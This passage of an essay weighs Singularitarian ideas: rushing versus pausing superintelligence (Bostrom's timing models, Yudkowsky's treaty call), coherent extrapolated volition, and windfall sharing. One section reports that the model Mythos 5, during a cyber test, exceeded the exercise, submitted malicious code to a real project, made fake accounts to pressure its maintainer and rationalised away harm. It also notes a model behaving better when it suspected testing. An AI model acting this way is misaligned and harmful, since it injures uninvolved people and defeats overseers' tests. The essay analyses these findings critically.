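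Yudkowsky's view of the power of intelligence has changed much less. In 2008 he still called intelligence "the lever that lifts worlds". He had wanted to build a superintelligence quickly because he expected it to be powerful and good. Once he stopped believing that it would be good, he saw its power as the reason not to build it.

### A model that recognised harm and attacked anyway

Current AI models, unlike any machine in 1997, can make moral judgements worth comparing with their behaviour, and a security test in July 2026 unexpectedly led to such a comparison. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In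 nine of the 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations.

In the worst case, an AI system submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this attack in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer. When asked, it usually answered after about four additions that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but when left to continue, it attacked every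 time even with all 16. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people.

This is evidence against the third premise, at least for current AI, because a model can give the right answer about harm without behaving accordingly. But the models gave the answers and carried out the attacks in separate runs, and may not have considered the question while attacking. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs included explicit reasoning about harm. A defender of the premise could say that a moral judgement can't motivate a mind that hasn't made it.

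Mythos 5 also often found reasons to dismiss the problem. For example, it noticed that the project had a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid justifications the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They think this may be motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. If so, a more intelligent model might just find more convincing justifications for continuing.

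Mythos 5 is not a superintelligence, so the experiment can't rule out that a much more intelligent system would act on its moral judgements. The model isn't a paperclip maximiser either, because it was pursuing a task people had given it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training in good behaviour may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

A newer model, Opus 5.5, did not attack in the replays. The researchers think one reason may be that it more often suspected a test of its alignment. A model with bad goals would also have a reason to behave well if it thought someone was testing it, so the result does not clearly support the old hope that more intelligent minds behave better.

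## Whether to hurry or wait

If a superintelligence would not automatically be kind, its makers need time to learn how to make it kind. The first Singularitarians, however, thought humanity had no time to spare. Yudkowsky gave most of his reasons for hurrying under two of his principles: Solidarity, that humanity's best chance is to reach the singularity as fast as possible, and Nonsuppression, that nobody should slow down anyone else's technology.

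### The original case for speed

The argument has three steps:

1. Sooner or later someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence. People can only choose which comes first, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience.
2. Leaving the choice to a later generation would not change it, but would condemn many people now alive to die of old age. All four of Yudkowsky's grandparents were living, and he wanted to keep it that way.
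3. Only coercion could cause a long delay, and it would drive the work into secrecy, probably in rogue states or terrorist groups.

Yudkowsky applied the third step even to nanotechnology, the technology he feared most. He believed it would inevitably lead to a very short worldwide war, yet he opposed banning or regulating it. One reason was the danger of secrecy. He also argued that transhumanists disagreed about which technology would destroy the world, so if each camp tried to suppress the other's, both would lose. He expected fear to spread, so that a law against nanotechnology would soon become a law against AI. And he didn't trust himself or anyone else to know which technologies humanity could do without. AI, for example, might need hardware that only nanotechnology could provide.

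He did allow governments to stop dangerous technologies from spreading, as they do with nuclear weapons. What he called "suicide" was suppressing their development.

The first step in Yudkowsky's argument looks weaker now, because nobody has built the nanotechnology weapons he feared. Other weapons could pose a similar threat, so waiting carries some risk, but that risk has to be compared with how much waiting reduces the danger from AI. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance each year that a superweapon destroys civilisation. Waiting is safer if a year of research lowers the chance of an AI disaster by one percentage point, but hurrying is safer if the reduction is only a tenth of a point. Yudkowsky could skip this comparison while he thought a superintelligence would probably be ethical, but without that assumption, the superintelligence might itself destroy civilisation.

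The second step is true but incomplete. At his figure of 150,000 deaths a day, up to 55 million people would die during a year's delay, or about 0.7% of the eight billion people alive. But a one-percentage-point risk of human extinction equals 80 million expected deaths. Counting only deaths, a year's delay is therefore worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. The daily death toll is a strong argument against delays that achieve nothing, but not against delays that make AI much safer.

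Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also lists secrecy among the ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move underground or to less cooperative countries, and governments that signed a treaty might cheat. He does not estimate how likely these outcomes are. Their likelihood probably depends on the technology. The leading AI models need huge data centres, which are harder to hide than a small laboratory, but researchers can work on better algorithms almost anywhere. Secret projects would also usually be slower than open ones, so a ban that some developers evade might still delay superintelligence, but it might also let less careful people build it first.

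Yudkowsky's humility is a good reason to be equally wary of banning things and of launching a singularity on everyone else's behalf.

### Why safety outweighs speed in *Astronomical Waste*

Bostrom once made a case for urgency that makes 150,000 deaths a day look tiny. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counted the people who will never live because humanity has not yet colonised space. He used the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

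- It has about 10^13 stars, and an advanced civilisation could use each star to power computers doing 10^42 operations a second. That makes 10^55 operations a second in total.
- Simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second, so there would be room for 10^38 minds at once.
- If each life lasts a century, every century of delay costs 10^38 lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss is roughly 10^29 lives a second.

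Readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person can count biological humans instead. With ten billion around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who wants as much well-being in the world as possible should put avoiding disaster ahead of speed, even though speed might seem to matter most. His reason was that a civilisation that destroys itself cannot colonise space. He called such a disaster an existential risk, meaning one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects.

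He gave the result without the working, but it is short. Suppose the stars will support people for T years and the number of people stays the same throughout. A delay of D years then loses a fraction D/T of all the lives there could have been. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point gains 0.01 of them. The two are equal when

D = 0.01 × T

If T is a billion years, D is 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of "over 10 million years". The 10^29 lives lost each second are a tiny fraction of the total, because a billion years contains about 30 million billion seconds.

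The calculation doesn't justify actually waiting 10 million years, because it assumes that waiting is safe and that a life in the distant future counts as much as one today. If other dangers gave humanity a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a delay of about ten years would cancel out the one-point reduction in risk. If people discounted the future by just 1% a year, avoiding one percentage point of risk would justify a delay of only about a year. Bostrom's advice was to "minimize existential risk", which could mean hurrying if Yudkowsky was right about superweapons.

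Bostrom also considered people who reject this way of counting. On the person-affecting view, our actions matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Almost nobody in the distant future falls into that group, because even small changes now affect who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg. A delay would therefore change who is born, so it would not make any particular future person worse off. Extinction would still be terrible on this view, but mainly because it would cut short the lives of people alive at the time, by an average of perhaps 40 years each.

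People alive today might have much more to lose if a singularity or a cure for ageing arrived in time to save them. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of that below 1%. A utilitarian who held the person-affecting view would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of people dying of old age first, and would care about speed much more than other utilitarians do.

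### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Twenty-three years later, Bostrom worked out this second case in detail. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die than like playing Russian roulette with everyone's life, the comparison critics of AI companies often make. He points out that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too. About 170,000 people die every day.

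His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30. He assumes that with a superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. People of that age have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and at that constant rate the average person would live roughly another 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

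Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97%.

The general version uses m₀ for the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and m₁ for the chance afterwards. If these chances stay constant, life expectancy is 1/m₀ without superintelligence and 1/m₁ with it. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is then better if

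(1 − x) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀

which rearranges to

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

If superintelligence raises people's remaining years from 40 to only 60, and life gets no better, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or one third. If life also becomes twice as good, the threshold rises to two thirds.

The one-third result is in some ways more surprising than the 97%, because it does not depend on a cure for ageing. But both thresholds are only break-even points. A launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone would leave people with about the same life expectancy as no launch, and the model does not include the option of waiting to make the launch safer.

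### How long to wait

The timing model adds that option. The risk starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it by the same proportion every year. Bostrom calls the continuous rate of this decline r, but it has nothing to do with the growth exponent, so it is s here. After t years the risk is p₀e^(−st), and a person's expected years of life are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−st))/m₁

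The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the years people gain if it does. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives a simple rule, which is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s)

For example, if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, s is 0.105 and p* is about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. The table gives this threshold for several speeds of progress, with waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

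| Fall in risk each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

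In the model, launching early is best when progress is either very slow or very fast. When progress is very slow, each year of waiting makes the launch only slightly safer while people keep dying, so it is best to launch straight away despite a high risk. When progress is very fast, it is best to wait until the risk is much lower, but that takes only a year or two. The longest waits are at intermediate speeds, where research makes the launch safer quickly enough to justify waiting but still takes longer to finish.

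The model's death rate is too high for a short wait. It assumes that people have an average of 40 years left and a constant chance of dying, which works out to 2.5% a year. For eight billion people, that would be about 550,000 deaths a day, more than three times Bostrom's figure of 170,000. Real deaths are concentrated among the old, so far fewer people would die in the next few years. With the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year, the threshold for 10% yearly progress falls from 19% to about 6%, and the wait from a 50% risk becomes much longer than 9.4 years. The error shrinks over longer delays because the people alive today would grow older and die at a higher rate.

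### What lengthens or shortens the wait

Most people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 40 more years is worth about 18 years of life now, and one of 1,400 more years is worth only about 33. The longer life expectancy is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much, and the now-or-never threshold drops from 97% to 44%.

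Discounting also makes some of the waits very long. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately under Bostrom's original model, but to wait 142 years under the discounted version. By then, only about 3% of the people whose interests count in the model would still be alive.

A higher discount rate shortens the wait instead of lengthening it if life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer, because impatient people want the better life sooner. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if quality of life stays the same. If life becomes twice as good, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

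Bostrom also accounts for aversion to risk. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die on the spot, so he values each extra year somewhat less than the last. In the same example, with a 3% discount rate and life twice as good, this lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years. Launching on the best date still carries about a 21% chance that everyone dies.

In a more realistic version, researchers cannot launch AGI yet, and safety work goes faster once they have the finished system to study. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall". In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, research cuts the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year, then slows down. If the risk is 50% at the start, the best plan is to wait 1.3 years after AGI exists before launching it. If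 people could also speed up development, it would be even better to build AGI at once and then wait the same 1.3 years. Bostrom bases his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" on this result.

The slogan depends heavily on the windfall, and Bostrom assumed the windfall's size. In this scenario, it cuts the risk by nearly half in 1.3 years. Someone who expects most safety research to require decades of basic science would get a different answer. Rushing to AGI also gives up the safety work people would have done before it arrived.

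He then adds safety tests, so the decision depends on their results as well as on the date. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone still passes four times out of five. Repeated tests can expose a very dangerous system, but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They would be even less informative if the AI behaved better when it suspected it was being tested, which researchers have already seen with Opus 5.5.

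People have less reason to hurry towards AGI if they expect ordinary medicine or narrower AI systems to slow ageing soon. Bostrom calculates that if people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without AGI, a 50-year wait would harm them no more than a ten-year wait does now.

### Whose lives count

Both papers follow from what Bostrom wrote in 2003, and they seem to contradict each other because they count different people. In *Astronomical Waste*, a death during a delay is a tragedy, but other people will still fill the galaxies, so the total hardly changes. In the 2026 paper, nobody can replace the person who died, who has lost 1,400 years of life.

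In the 2003 argument, reducing the risk by one percentage point justified a delay of more than 10 million years. In the basic timing model, the same reduction justifies a delay of about five months when the risk is already low, or somewhat over a year with the actual death rate. No discovery about AI could close this gap, because it comes from a moral choice about whether to count people who might never exist.

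Many people hold a view between these two. They care most about the living but would give up something to keep humanity going. Suppose they would accept a 10% shorter life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the example where a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, which would cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. Even modest concern for the future makes a large difference, because the extra years of waiting shorten the life expectancy of people now alive relatively little and remove much of the remaining danger.

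### Objections and Bostrom's replies

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk, was dismayed that Bostrom, who had done so much to make people worry about extinction, had written such a paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for rushing and, if challenged, answer that he was only seeing where one moral view leads. Häggström thinks scholars are responsible for which questions they study first, especially when the analysis they postpone might come too late.

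Philosophers ordinarily work out what a view implies without endorsing it, and Bostrom defended this method in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He compared it to one group in a "moral parliament", whose members each get some say, and thought it worth finding out what that group would want. The objection is stronger against the paper's wording, because its conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this is only appropriate if future generations don't count.

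Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, predicted on LessWrong that people would quote the paper as general support for acceleration. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, soon summarized it under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The heading omits Bostrom's caveat that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy.

Kulveit also objected that the model measures people's years and quality of life but leaves out most of what they want. Parents want their children to live happily, and many people don't want the world to end even after their own deaths. Bostrom replied that concern for children does favour waiting, but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, and the two might roughly cancel out. This answers only part of the objection, because a grandmother who wants her family to continue for centuries also cares about descendants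 who don't exist yet, and no matching concern favours hurrying.

The commenters disagreed about how common such wishes are. One was sure that a politician, if asked, would call it a catastrophe for everyone to become infertile but live happily until they died. Another replied that people are having fewer children, spend little on preventing distant dangers and, in one survey, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. Both could be right, since people can be horrified by extinction and still do very little to prevent it. But if they are horrified at all, a model that gives extinction no weight beyond the deaths it causes does not reflect their values as it is supposed to.

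Häggström's most important objection is about consent, which he notes Bostrom does not discuss at all. He asks for the consent of a "solid majority of the world's population", since requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a permanent ban. The surgery analogy makes the omission more obvious, because a surgeon who operated without asking would be committing a crime, however good the odds. Bostrom answered a similar comment on LessWrong by separating the question of who should decide from the question of what the consequences would be. A patient makes the final decision but still needs someone to work out the risks, and people can likewise study the consequences of launching a superintelligence whoever ought to decide. He added that the real decision would probably come from processes that were neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

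That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify acting on the result without asking. The head of an AI company would be the most likely person to do so, and Häggström worries in particular that the paper will encourage Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to press ahead.

Consent matters more because people's interests conflict. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. A healthy 20-year-old could wait decades for a safer launch. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off will therefore tend to favour speed, provided that they would actually live longer as a result.

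One objection to an early launch is that people who reach 70 have already had a full life, so society should protect the young from the risk. Bostrom thinks this confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it doesn't show that they would accept a one-in-five chance of killing their grandchildren to do so.

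### Accelerate or ban?

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, takes the argument for speed further than Bostrom does. It began on Twitter in 2022, and its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos". Its supporters argue that life and civilisation have always grown by capturing and using more energy, and that markets and technology continue this process. They think nobody understands the process well enough to steer it centrally, so people should build AI as fast as possible and governments should not interfere. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a harsh version of the medical argument in a 2023 manifesto, comparing preventable deaths caused by delaying AI to murder.

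This is close to Yudkowsky's principle of Nonsuppression, including its distrust of anyone who claims to know which technologies are too dangerous. But the argument from energy explains at most what tends to happen, and people can still reasonably want something else. Andreessen counts the people who die because AI comes late but leaves out those who might die because it comes too soon. Bostrom counts both and finds that waiting is often better, even on a moral view unusually favourable to speed.

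Yudkowsky is now at the other end of the debate. In April 2026 he published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a title that contradicts what he wrote in 2000. He and Soares want an international treaty that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better AI algorithms. Since they expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, they think no benefit could justify building one now. They also think no country could make itself safe by stopping alone, because a superintelligence built anywhere would kill people everywhere. The treaty would have no end date, but according to Bostrom they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

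Part of this disagreement is factual. In Bostrom's own basic model, if the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to wait 35 years before launching. If the risk never falls, he would never launch. But after the 35-year wait, the risk would still be 69%, which nobody who cares about humanity's survival for its own sake could accept. Better evidence about AI safety would therefore narrow the dispute but not end it.

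Bostrom's main objections to a ban are practical. A treaty strict enough to stop secret projects might need a worldwide system of control that could become totalitarian, while a weak one would leave the work to whoever was willing to cheat. If computers and algorithms kept improving during a pause, progress afterwards might be dangerously sudden. A temporary ban might also become permanent, because each new group of leaders could find its own reasons to delay the launch. He prefers a short pause late in development, ideally by a company far enough ahead to stop without losing its lead. He admits that this is difficult when the leading companies are only a few months apart, and suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

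People can prepare for such a pause without agreeing on when it should begin. The philosopher William MacAskill had criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but in the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* he wrote that being able to slow AI down later would be "extremely valuable". To have that option, governments would first have to learn to monitor data centres and check that other countries were keeping their promises. If they waited until a test showed that a system was dangerous, they might have only months to do this.

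## What benefit for everyone would require

Making superintelligence safer, by a pause or any other means, would not determine who benefits from it. The fifth Singularitarian assumption is that everyone will. That could mean everyone shares in the outcome, everyone's values count, or everyone has a say in what happens. These are separate demands, since a king could feed all his subjects well and correctly guess what they would want on reflection, yet never let them vote.

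### One fate for everybody

Globalism, one of the four principles that define a Singularitarian, requires people to share whatever fate they expect for most of humanity. Yudkowsky wrote that a Singularitarian may hope to become a god only if they believe everyone else can become one too. Someone who expects machines to exterminate humanity must expect to die as well. Someone who thinks the first group to build AI will control the universe must be willing to let another Singularitarian build it.

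A Singularitarian must want the singularity to benefit everyone, but doesn't have to be altruistic. Yudkowsky compared this to libertarianism, which people can support for selfish reasons, although someone who wants liberty only for himself isn't a libertarian. He called someone who wants only a private singularity a "posthumanist" instead of a Singularitarian.

He was also confident that a private singularity would not happen. He thought any technology this powerful would affect all humans in exactly the same way, "like a tidal wave washing across a pond", and that the differences between people would be too small to matter.

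The comparison to a tidal wave works for a superintelligence that doesn't care about people, since an AI that turned the Earth into paperclips would kill its owner along with everyone else. It doesn't work for a machine that follows instructions. Such a machine could serve one person and treat another as an obstacle, and more power would let it do so more thoroughly. Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to respect everyone's choices, but it would do so because its makers had designed it to, not because it was powerful.

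Solving the alignment problem could make a private singularity easier. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma. A misaligned AI might disempower humanity, while an aligned one would use its power to pursue human goals, and plausibly "no human can be trusted with that amount of power".

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn describe several ways wealth and power could become concentrated. Wages are more evenly spread than income from capital, so AI that replaces workers would tend to widen inequality. Whoever controlled the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Automated surveillance and security could let rulers stay in power without public support. Bostrom and his coauthors think extreme concentration is more likely during a transition to superintelligence than in ordinary times, though they don't predict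 any of these outcomes.

Yudkowsky admitted that his confidence was only a personal opinion. Without that confidence, Globalism is just a rule about what Singularitarians may aim for, and it gives other people no assurance. The rule is also easy to satisfy, since even a singularity that killed everyone would meet it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky made a more demanding proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. By "volition" he meant what a person would want with better information and more thought. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, and the diamond is in box B, then Fred's volition is to have box B. An AI would apply this idea to all of humanity, roughly as follows:

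1. Model every living person's mind in enough detail to predict how their wishes would change.
2. Work out what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish they were. Include what people would learn from each other.
3. Estimate how reliable each answer is. Yudkowsky called unpredictability "spread" and self-contradiction "muddle". "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the answer to the person today.
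4. Look for wishes that many people share strongly and few oppose.
5. Act on those wishes and leave other choices open.
6. Ask whether people would, on reflection, prefer a different system. If so, replace this one.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe are the only people in the world, and an AI looks after their village.

| Question | What they say now | What they would want on reflection | What the AI does |
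|---|---|---|---|
| Where should the well go? | Ana and Ben say by the mill, Chloe says on the hill | All three choose the hill, because the ground by the mill is poisoned | Digs on the hill |
| Should Chloe leave? | Ben says yes | Ben says no, because he was acting on a grudge and wishes he didn't hold grudges | Lets her stay |
| Should they cut down the old oak? | Ana and Ben would slightly prefer to, Chloe is strongly against it | The same | Leaves the tree alone |
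| Which god should they worship? | Each names a different one | They still disagree | Leaves it to them |

Ana and Ben lose the vote on the oak even though they outnumber their opponent two to one, because the strength of people's wishes counts as well as their numbers. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen, in case its predictions were wrong. Two days later he decided that people might want to choose such rules for themselves at step 6.

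People's wishes might not converge, no matter how much they learned. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract problem about a simulation. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that inconsistent values are useful because people evolved to cope with very different circumstances. It concludes that nobody could reduce these values to a single function for an AI to maximise.

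Yudkowsky replied that many disagreements come from factual mistakes, or from feelings that people would rather not have. He also thought hatreds tend to cancel out, because people who hate each other, like Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, wanted opposite things, while people who love everyone, like Gandhi, want compatible things. If some wishes still conflict, the AI can leave those matters alone. In his later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI stops a paperclip maximiser from eating people but doesn't interfere with people's choice of pizza toppings. If it finds no agreement on anything, it shuts down.

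This answers much of the objection, because the AI does not have to force everyone's values into a single set. But it also makes the proposal more modest, since the AI might cure diseases and prevent wars but leave disputes over religion and property unresolved. Doing nothing can also favour one side. If two families claim the same field, leaving the matter alone favours the one already farming it.

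The next problem is whom to include. Yudkowsky would give equal weight to everyone now alive, including babies and isolated tribes that have never heard of AI. He leaves out animals, the dead and possible aliens. He argues that the extrapolated humans will decide to include them if that is right, whereas if the programmers include them by mistake, it may be impossible to undo. He also gives the political reason that living people, unlike the dead, can object to being left out.

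One commenter on Arbital pointed out that other people would disagree about who should count and how much. A rich person might want weight to depend on present influence, and a parent of many children might want future generations to count. The commenter also doubted that equal weights would prevent conflict, because they would drastically reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to stop the project.

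A majority might also be selfish even after reflection. For example, 90% of people might want it to be legal to own artificial people and hurt them. In 2004 Yudkowsky accepted this as "a real possibility" and refused to add a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. His later version gives the project's contributors a yes-or-no vote, also based on what they would want on reflection. If they reject the result, the AI removes the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power, and tries again. This might prevent a terrible outcome, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

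Thomas Cederborg found another danger in one method of bargaining between conflicting wishes. Suppose that if the bargaining fails, one person chosen at random rules the world. Of every 100 people, 99 would create a heaven, worth 1 to everyone else, and one would create a hell, worth −100. The expected value of failure is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

An empty future, worth 0, would be better than that, so the 1% could demand almost everything in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled the method out. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to build the system.

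Even without such flaws, the builders choose the starting definitions. Yudkowsky tried to limit their power by imagining that al-Qaeda was writing the AI and asking himself what advice he would give its programmers. He would tell them to distrust their present beliefs and include everyone, so he thought he should do the same. Under his proposal, the builders could switch the AI off, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no, but they must not steer the AI.

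That is good advice for people who already want to be fair, but it can't stop anyone else. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) complained that Yudkowsky discounted the politics before a singularity. By the time an AI could extrapolate anyone's wishes, somebody would already have won the contest to build it.

The proposal may also be too difficult to carry out. *Position* (2026) objects that it requires solving the whole problem of predicting idealised wishes, and that an AI might lie to people if it concluded that their wiser selves would approve. Yudkowsky himself no longer recommends the proposal for the first powerful AI, which he thinks should do a limited task. He thinks coherent extrapolated volition might be a goal for the second.

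### Sharing the money

People can share money without agreeing on how to spend it. Bostrom and colleagues argue for sharing it, and give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She bears part of the risk from superintelligence without having agreed to it, so fairness requires that she also get part of the benefit. Nobody will be able to compensate her if things go badly.

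They also calculate that paying $40,000 a year to each of 7.6 billion people would cost $304 trillion, which is nearly four times what the world produced in 2017 but only 5% of the output of an economy 75 times as large. Growing that much takes about six doublings, which would be roughly two centuries at the past century's pace but six years if output doubled every year. They argue that in a world that rich, it matters most that the owners of the wealth give at least something.

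The main ways of making them give something differ in who would have to pay and who could make them:

| Mechanism | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | AI companies that sign it | Profit above a set share of world output | Courts, under the contract |
| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation, from its stake in OpenAI | The foundation's decision to spend | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |
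| Token tax | AI companies | Revenue from people using their models | Tax authorities |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | AI companies, at least in part | A new law | The US government |
| Sanders's wealth fund | Owners of AI companies, in shares | Yearly receipts of $200 million, if the bill becomes law | The US government |

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output and 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1%. It would owe 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. In trillions of dollars, it would owe

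0.01 × (2.68 − 0.268) + 0.2 × (5 − 2.68) = 0.488

or about $488 billion a year. This would be the largest corporate donation in history by far, but if ten billion people shared it equally, each would get about $49. The clause could pay for retraining or relief for the poorest, but it could not support everyone unless profits were much larger.

The promise is supposed to be cheap to make, because most companies will never earn such profits. O'Keefe and colleagues put its expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million for a company with a 1% chance of a windfall. Their stated assumptions seem to give about $1 billion, but a large technology company could afford either. They argue that the low expected cost also makes the promise legal, because American courts judge a company's decisions by what its managers could expect at the time. The promise therefore gets harder to justify to shareholders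 as a windfall becomes more likely, and the forecasts of late 2026, if taken seriously, imply that the promise will not stay cheap for long.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a possible side benefit of having every company promise to give away part of the prize. The companies would then be competing for a smaller prize, which might give them less reason to cut corners on safety.

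Enforcement is harder. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting. *The intelligence dividend*, a later proposal, would count all of a company's profits to avoid disputes over which ones came from AI. *England & Wales & Windfalls* points out that a company could choose which country's law governs its promise. A company could use that choice either to bind itself or to leave itself a way out.

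Someone would also have to distribute the money. The Future of Life Institute describes a possible fund in which everyone born on Earth would own a share. According to the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, such a trust would pay the poorest people first and gradually raise the minimum income. Its planners were still working on how to govern it.

OpenAI made a broader promise in its 2018 charter, declaring that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and committing to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all. The charter doesn't specify an amount or give members of the public a right to sue. In 2019, however, OpenAI capped investors' profits. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the caps would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. This worked much like a windfall clause triggered by investors' returns.

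OpenAI removed the limits on profit when it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation can use its stake without waiting for a windfall, and it promised to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks. But the limits would have mattered most if OpenAI became extremely valuable, as Singularitarians expect, and in that case other shareholders will now keep most of the gains.

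The foundation still appoints the company's board. The company is now a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against its stated mission. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for failing to do so. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can also act, and they obtained commitments on safety and control before allowing the restructuring. The girl in Azerbaijan has no such power. Critics can cite the public's lack of a representative on the board as evidence that "benefit to humanity" serves an elite.

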